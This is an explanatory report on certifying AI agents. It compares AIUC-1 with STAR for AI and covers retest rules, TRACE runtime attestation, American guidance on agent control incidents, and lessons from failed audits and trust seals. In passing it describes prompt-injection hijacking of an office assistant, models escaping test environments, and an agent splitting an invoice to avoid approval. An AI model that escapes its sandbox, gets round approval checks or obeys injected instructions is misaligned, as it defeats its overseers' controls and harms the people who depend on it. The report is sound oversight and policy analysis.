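AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an agent, it may lose a customer for both certification and insurance. Zeltser himself compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

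AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because the company loses money if a certified agent causes damage. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to repay investors when they gave bad bonds good ratings. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, goes further in *AIUC $40m*, arguing that an underwriter who prices jailbreaks and data leaks into a premium will discipline companies faster than any framework document. Insurers do have an advantage over most certifiers, because they learn of failures when customers file claims.

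How well this works depends on the amounts involved. In a hypothetical example, AIUC earns 30,000 euros a year from certifying and insuring one supplier's agent, and testers find a weakness that adds a 2% yearly chance of a million-euro claim. The expected cost is 20,000 euros a year, so AIUC would still profit by passing the agent. At a 4% chance, the expected cost rises to 40,000 euros, and AIUC should insist on a repair. But if other insurers carry 80% of each claim, as is common when a young company sells large policies, AIUC's own expected cost falls to 8,000 euros, and passing the agent is profitable again.

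The incentive also applies only to agents that AIUC insures and losses that its policies cover. AIUC pays no claims for a supplier that takes the certificate without buying insurance. An insurer worried about prompt injection can protect itself by excluding it from the policy, raising the premium or capping the payout, none of which makes the agent safer. Neely advises company directors to ask who underwrites their AI suppliers and what the policy excludes. A buyer may learn more from the exclusions than from the certificate, since the exclusions show which losses the people who tested the agent were unwilling to pay for.

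Insurers can also misjudge risk even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, companies such as Ambac and MBIA insured mortgage securities and stood to lose heavily if these failed. They still insured bad ones because they misjudged how many could fail at once. Agents carry a similar risk, since many run on the same few models and an attack that beats one model can also work on others. One well-written malicious message could therefore lead to claims from many customers in the same week. AIUC recognises this danger and has asked financial regulators to monitor how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform.

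On balance, AIUC's insurance is a modest reason to trust the certificate. It would be a stronger reason if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears, how many certified agents it insures, and how many claims it has paid. An outside accreditation body could also review the attack tests without AIUC having to give up its insurance business.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI extends STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), its long-running programme for cloud providers. At level 1, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers in the Alliance's registry. Level 2 adds an outside assessment that builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

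Both levels are based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for cloud-based AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to 6clicks, a marketplace for compliance software. That is nearly five times the number of requirements in AIUC-1, because the matrix covers far more of ordinary security. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing companies that provide AI applications, auditors look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, but do not have to carry out such tests themselves. They also check that independent audits take place at least once every 12 months.

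Neither level certifies an individual agent. AIUC-1 does cover agents themselves, and Schellman says AIUC developed it with the Alliance, the law firm Orrick and the research organisation MITRE. A supplier that holds both certificates has therefore met two sets of criteria that were not written wholly independently.

| | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI, level 1 | STAR for AI, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A named agent and its controls | An organisation's AI controls | An organisation's AI controls |
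| Live attacks | Yes, by AIUC | None required from outsiders | The auditor looks for records of them |
| Frequency | Yearly audit, tests at least every three months | When the organisation updates its answers | Independent audit at least every 12 months |
| Independence | The supplier pays an auditor that AIUC accredits, and AIUC tests, certifies and insures | None, since the organisation assesses itself | The organisation pays an outside certifier, and ISO/IEC 42001 has separate accreditation bodies |
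| What the public sees | That a certificate exists, but not the test records | The organisation's answers | The registry entry, but not the auditor's working papers |

AIUC-1 is more relevant to the office assistant because it is the only one of the two schemes that requires anyone to attack the agent. STAR for AI separates roles better at level 2, and its level 1 answers are public, so a customer can hold a supplier to them. A buyer who can get only one document should ask for the results of the latest quarterly AIUC-1 test. Zeltser gives similar advice, arguing that the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

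### Seals without an accredited assessor

Any company can put its own "agent security certified" badge on its website. If no outside body assessed the agent, the badge is at most a supplier's declaration, and if the badge doesn't name a standard, readers will struggle to tell what the supplier has declared.

Free test kits add to the confusion. One open-source kit offers "pre-certification" for AIUC-1, although suppliers run the tests on their own agents. It advertises 100% coverage of the security domain but lists only four requirements there, while the July text of the standard has ten. Such kits can help suppliers find faults before an audit, but a passing score does not earn a certificate, and the supplier chooses the attacks and when to stop testing.

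A buyer can usually spot a meaningless certification seal by asking who issued it, who accredited the assessor, and which version of the agent the assessor examined. The buyer should then confirm the answers with the issuer, using contact details from somewhere other than the supplier's website. If the issuer and the supplier are the same company, the buyer should treat the seal as advertising and ask for the test results instead.

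## Keeping a certificate valid, and what certificates have been worth

The company can connect a new tool to the office assistant the day after the certifier finishes testing the assistant. Even under AIUC-1, which requires new attack tests at least every three months, the tool could run for most of that period before a tester encountered it. The certifier therefore needs rules about which changes the company must report and which require new tests.

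### Which changes call for a retest

When an agent changes, it makes more sense for a certifier to work out which evidence the change affects than to demand a full retest. Skilled attackers are expensive, and a company that has to pay for two weeks of their time after each update will put off updates, including security fixes. The payment server refuses an unapproved payment of 501 euros whichever model requests it, so that result still holds after a change of model. Testers would need to measure the attack success rate again, because they measured it on the old model.

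In the table below, a full retest means bringing back the attackers and repeating the tests for overreach. A partial retest repeats only the tests that depend on the changed part. A notice means the company records the change and tells the certifier.

| Change to the office assistant | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Full | Resistance to hijacking and overreach may both differ |
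| New tool that browses the web or runs code | Full | It adds a source of hostile text or a new kind of harm |
| New read-only tool for the staff phone list | Partial | The certifier has to read its description and confirm that outsiders can't write to the list |
| Payment limit raised from 500 to 600 euros | Partial | The server should now refuse 601 euros, and the worst daily loss is higher |
| New permission to edit suppliers' bank details | Full | A hijacked assistant could redirect payments that the company's other checks rely on |
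| Edited system prompt | Partial | Small changes in wording can alter what the model does |
| Changed tool description | Partial, with the tool disconnected until then | The new text may contain instructions |
| Newly published attack | Partial | The assistant is the same, but the old tests did not include this attack |
| Permission removed | Notice | The assistant can do less than before, though it may look for a way around the loss |

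The system prompt is the entry companies are most likely to dispute, because people edit prompts often and most edits are harmless. But an edit can remove written rules like OpenAI's confirmation policy, which sharply reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions in testing.

A quick automated test can check most edits. Suppose 5 of a fixed set of 500 attacks succeeded at the last assessment, a rate of 1%. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of 10 or more successes in a new run is only about 3%. If the rate has risen to 3%, that chance is about 93%. The certifier could call the attackers back whenever a run reaches 10 successes. These figures assume independent attempts, so the 500 attacks should differ in more than wording.

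Someone also has to watch for new attacks. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, the AI Policy Network and others proposed shared resources for this to NIST, including a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for software. Without such a database, the certificate should name the person who follows new attacks and set a deadline for trying them. The tester should adapt each attack to the assistant's own tools, because an attack written for a coding agent may fail on an office assistant for reasons unrelated to security.

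Urgent security fixes need an exception. The company should install them at once and then have, say, 30 days to complete any retest. Because many small changes can add up to a different product, the certifier should repeat the full test once a year even if the company has sent only notices.

### Proof of what is running

All these rules depend on the company reporting its changes, some of which it may not know about. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a standard that could help. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

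TRACE produces a signed record of how an agent ran. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), the record includes the model, the environment it ran in, the data's classification, and the rules that were supposed to apply. TRACE draws on six existing standards, including SPIFFE, which gives programs their identities. For the office assistant, the process would look roughly like this.

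1. The harness starts inside a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the cloud provider's administrators can't read it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
3. As the assistant works, the loaded software adds the policies, data classifications and tools to the record.
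4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate.
5. Whoever relies on the result, such as the company's bank, decides whether to deal with the assistant.

The roles in the last two steps come from IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which gives the example of a bank's system refusing to transact with another system that isn't known to be in a good state. It also suggests reducing such a system's access or taking it out of service. A certifier could enforce a suspension the same way, if the payment server stopped accepting requests from an assistant whose fingerprint had changed.

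In this arrangement the chip directly attests only to the software it loaded, and the rest of the record depends on that software to report it accurately. If the harness fetches its system prompt from a database after it starts, someone could edit the prompt without changing the fingerprint. An assessor can test for this by changing one word of the system prompt, one tool description and one permission, and checking which changes appear in the record. The same problem arises if the model runs on another company's servers, unless that company supplies its own record.

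The chip's proof can also be faked. In December 2024, the paper "BadRAM" showed that someone with brief physical access to a server's memory modules could fake AMD's proof with about 10 dollars of equipment. AMD issued a fix.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claims more for TRACE than its design supports. According to Poireault, he said that wide adoption would let people control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". The record for the assistant that mailed the supplier contracts to a stranger would correctly show the approved model, an unmodified harness, a policy that permits mail to outsiders, and the use of the file and mail tools. An investigator could prove from this record that the assistant had used the mail tool, but not that a stranger's email had prompted the assistant to do so.

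The record is still useful for detecting changes. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force, and uses the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as its example. Anthropic's test environments also illustrate the problem, since they had internet access despite instructions stating that they didn't. A signed description of the environment might have exposed that mismatch if someone had compared it with the instructions.

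*TRACE v0.1* (2026) is still a developer preview and may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0, so a certifier would be unwise to require it yet. Its reference library was downloaded almost 135,000 times in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many agents use it, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

### American guidance on agent incidents

Some failures come to light only when an agent does harm. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases, after several companies' models had broken out of their test environments that summer. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The NSA goes further in a press release (2026) and strongly encourages every organisation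 using the technology to adopt them.

The guidance centers on the "control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

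If the office assistant splits a 900-euro invoice to avoid approval, that is a control incident. If it mails out contracts because a stranger told it to by email, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If it tries to pay the 900 euros in a single payment and the payment server rejects it, the company has probably had a near-miss, which the agencies define as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

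A new kind of incident was worth defining because the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident largely concerns events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and an agent often has authority to take the action that does the damage. The Technology Policy Institute notes that Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The new definition fills much of this gap, but it makes classification depend on the cause. A company may not know the cause for weeks, since hijacking and overreach can leave identical log entries. In its press release, the NSA describes control incidents more simply, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include a hijacking.

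Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices by stage. The last column applies each to the office assistant.

| Stage | Practice | What it could mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | One switch that stops all payments |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | A drill, and an address where suppliers can report strange emails from the assistant |
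| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An alert when two payments refer to one invoice |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitoring | A planted split payment, to see whether the alert works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | A copy of the prompts and notes before anyone clears them |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Cancelling refresh tokens as well as access tokens |
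| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeating the failed test before payments restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Warning customers who received false bank details |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Knowing beforehand which authority to contact |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publishing the cause without the working attack |

Under the first practice, the agencies also ask for instructions that clearly state an agent's task and limits, which Anthropic's prompts had not done. They tell security staff to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Under the second, they want organisations to set criteria for scoring the severity of incidents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) adds that executives should take part personally in decisions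 to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks.

The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of using established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in but may have little experience of attacking a model, so a certifier could reasonably want both kinds of organisation on its list of auditors.

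Parnes (2026) makes the sharpest public objection, arguing in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does call for channels through which outsiders can report incidents and for coordination with those affected, but it relies on the organisation whose agent caused the harm to provide both voluntarily. If a supplier's customers pay a thief after reading the assistant's emails, the supplier needs to know within hours and needs the relevant logs, and voluntary guidance can't guarantee either.

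The guidance is also less useful to companies that build agents from freely available models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting, and note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A certifier could become the reporting channel for some of these companies, because it already has a contract with them.

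### When to report, suspend and withdraw

A certifier shouldn't make the duty to report an incident depend on its cause, which may be unclear at first. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more useful definition. Developers would write down the claims that make their system acceptable, and any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. They would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

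A certificate already contains such claims. If the office assistant's certificate states that no payment over 500 euros goes out without approval, a split invoice weakens that claim whether or not an attacker was involved. An overly broad reading of the rule would require a report for every new paper about prompt injection, so the certifier could limit the rule to events on the company's own installation and published attacks that work there.

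The 24-hour deadline is realistic for a first warning. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same deadline for actively exploited vulnerabilities, with fuller reports to follow. After recording its agent's breach, OpenAI took 29 days to write to the agency that runs Medicare. The contract should require the company to warn affected outsiders as well as the certifier, and to give those outsiders the log entries that concern them.

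Suspension is harder to get right, because a company that loses its certificate whenever it reports an incident will be tempted not to look for incidents. American aviation regulators face a similar problem, and they generally spare pilots a penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A certifier could follow the same principle and reserve its harshest penalties for companies that conceal incidents.

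| Situation | What the certifier does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports an incident and has already closed the path | Keeps the certificate and adds a public note | A successful retest of that outcome |
| The path is still open | Suspends the certificate for the affected tool | A fix and a successful retest |
| The company changed the model or permissions without telling the certifier | Suspends the whole certificate | The retest that the change required |
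| The company hid an incident, falsified evidence or advertised the certificate for a version it doesn't cover | Withdraws the certificate | A new assessment with different testers |

Partial suspension lets a certifier act on a fault without shutting down a customer's office. If hostile invoices can trigger payments, the company can turn off the payment tool and keep using the assistant for mail. International rules for certifying management systems, which cover ISO/IEC 27001, already let a certifier reduce the scope of a certificate. Under these rules, most suspensions should last no longer than six months, after which the certifier withdraws or narrows the certificate. An agent may have a new model by then, so 60 days would be a more suitable limit.

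The certifier should keep a public register of each certificate's status and the configuration it covers, so that buyers don't have to rely on a badge. Withdrawals should stay on the register permanently. Otherwise a supplier could apply to another scheme with an apparently clean history once the withdrawn certificate was removed.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

Even a certifier that follows all these rules might not help buyers find safer products. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, tested this for website seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. He took about half a million websites visited by customers of an American internet provider and checked which had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known seller of such seals at the time. He then compared this with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically, for instance by signing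 up with a fresh email address to see whether spam followed and by checking downloads for spyware.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so simple hobby pages that had no use for a seal don't fully explain it. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its members did not show the same problem.

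Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. An honest site with a good name gains little from a seal, while a site that visitors have reason to distrust gains a lot, so a seal that is easy to get attracts less trustworthy sites. The study shows that buyers can't assume safer firms are the ones that seek certificates. An agent supplier that has had an embarrassing incident may have the strongest reason to buy one. The study doesn't show that TRUSTe made any site worse, and it measured spam and unwanted software rather than resistance to break-ins.

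A later study, *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem et al., 2014), examined ten providers of website security seals and more than 8,000 sites that displayed them. The researchers also built a web shop with deliberate flaws and had providers scan it. Even the best scanner missed more than half of the flaws. Some seals disappeared when a site's owner failed to fix a problem found in a scan, which could alert attackers to the flaw. Before publishing a suspension, a certifier of agents should therefore make sure that the company has turned off the affected tool.

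### Cyber Essentials

The evidence for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, is more favorable. The scheme requires five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts, and protection against malware. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire that a certifier reviews. At the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems.

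Such and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed how well the safeguards would protect the networks of four small and medium-sized companies against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The safeguards would have fully or partly mitigated about 99% of the vulnerabilities. This supports the choice of safeguards, but the study assumed that companies apply them properly and didn't test whether certified companies do.

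The British government also reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This figure is based on real losses, but it compares companies that chose the scheme with companies that didn't. Suppose careful companies make 2 claims a year per 1,000 policies and careless ones make 25. If all the careful companies get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified companies will make 92% fewer claims even if the scheme changes nothing.

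An insurer, or a buyer choosing between two suppliers, can use a certificate as a sign that a company is careful, whether or not certification made it so. A government that wants to make certification compulsory can't rely on that sign, because careless companies would then hold certificates too. It needs to know how certification affects companies that get certified only because they have to.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from St. James's Place, a British wealth manager that reported a fall of about 80% in security incidents after making Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for the firms in its network. The requirement applied to careful and careless firms alike, so the result is better evidence of an effect than the insurance figure. But the company had no comparison group, and other security measures or a change in reporting could account for part of the fall. A stronger study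 would follow firms that had to certify under a new contract and compare them with similar firms that had no such contract.

None of the five Cyber Essentials safeguards would have stopped the email attack that stole the office assistant's contracts. But agent certification can borrow the scheme's idea of a short list of specific safeguards whose effect on known attacks outsiders can check. A daily payment cap enforced by the bank would fit on such a list.

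### Audits that missed the problem

Suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports only in confidence, so outsiders can seldom compare what an accountant examined with what later went wrong. A better-documented case is DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An audit firm had certified DigiNotar under a European standard for such issuers, but in the summer of 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google.

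Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that a single username and password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. These faults were elementary, and a tester with access to the network could have found them quickly. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had connected to what appeared to be a Google site that used the false certificate. This could have let someone read the users' mail.

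DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it didn't tell the public. The intrusion became public at the end of August, after a user in Iran noticed a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. But Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the request of the Dutch government, whose own websites depended on DigiNotar. A certifier may face similar pressure if thousands of offices rely on one agent, which is another reason to be able to suspend a single tool.

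A breach can follow a sound audit. Target, the American retailer, said it had been certified under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Later that year, intruders got in with a contractor's login and stole data on about 40 million cards. The assessors may have missed a fault, or the company may have changed something after they left. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of the configuration at the time of the audit and at the time of the breach.

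### Why some seals meant more than others

The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2014 that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual checks it had promised on companies holding its privacy seal. TRUSTe settled for 200,000 dollars, less than 200 dollars per missed check. If a check cost more than that, skipping it would have saved a certifier money even if it was certain to be caught. To make false certificates unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed what the certifier saves divided by the probability of getting caught. If the regulator catches one missed check in ten and each check costs 500 dollars, the fine must be more than 5,000 dollars per missed check caught.

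Browser makers had more power over DigiNotar because they could make its certificates worthless in a day. They had no financial interest in its survival and could check false certificates themselves once users reported them. Buyers of agents don't yet have anyone in that position. A bank could come close by refusing payments from assistants whose certificate is suspended, and an insurer could do so by refusing to renew a policy.

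Publishing results also lets outsiders find errors that neither the supplier nor the certifier has a reason to look for. Edelman needed only a list of TRUSTe's members and an independent measure of how sites behaved. Repeating the study for AI agents would require a public register of certified configurations, the dates of each suspension, and a record of incidents that includes uncertified agents. A certifier can publish the first two. The third requires reports from companies that a certifier can't penalize by withdrawing a certificate, so it will probably have to come from regulators or insurers.
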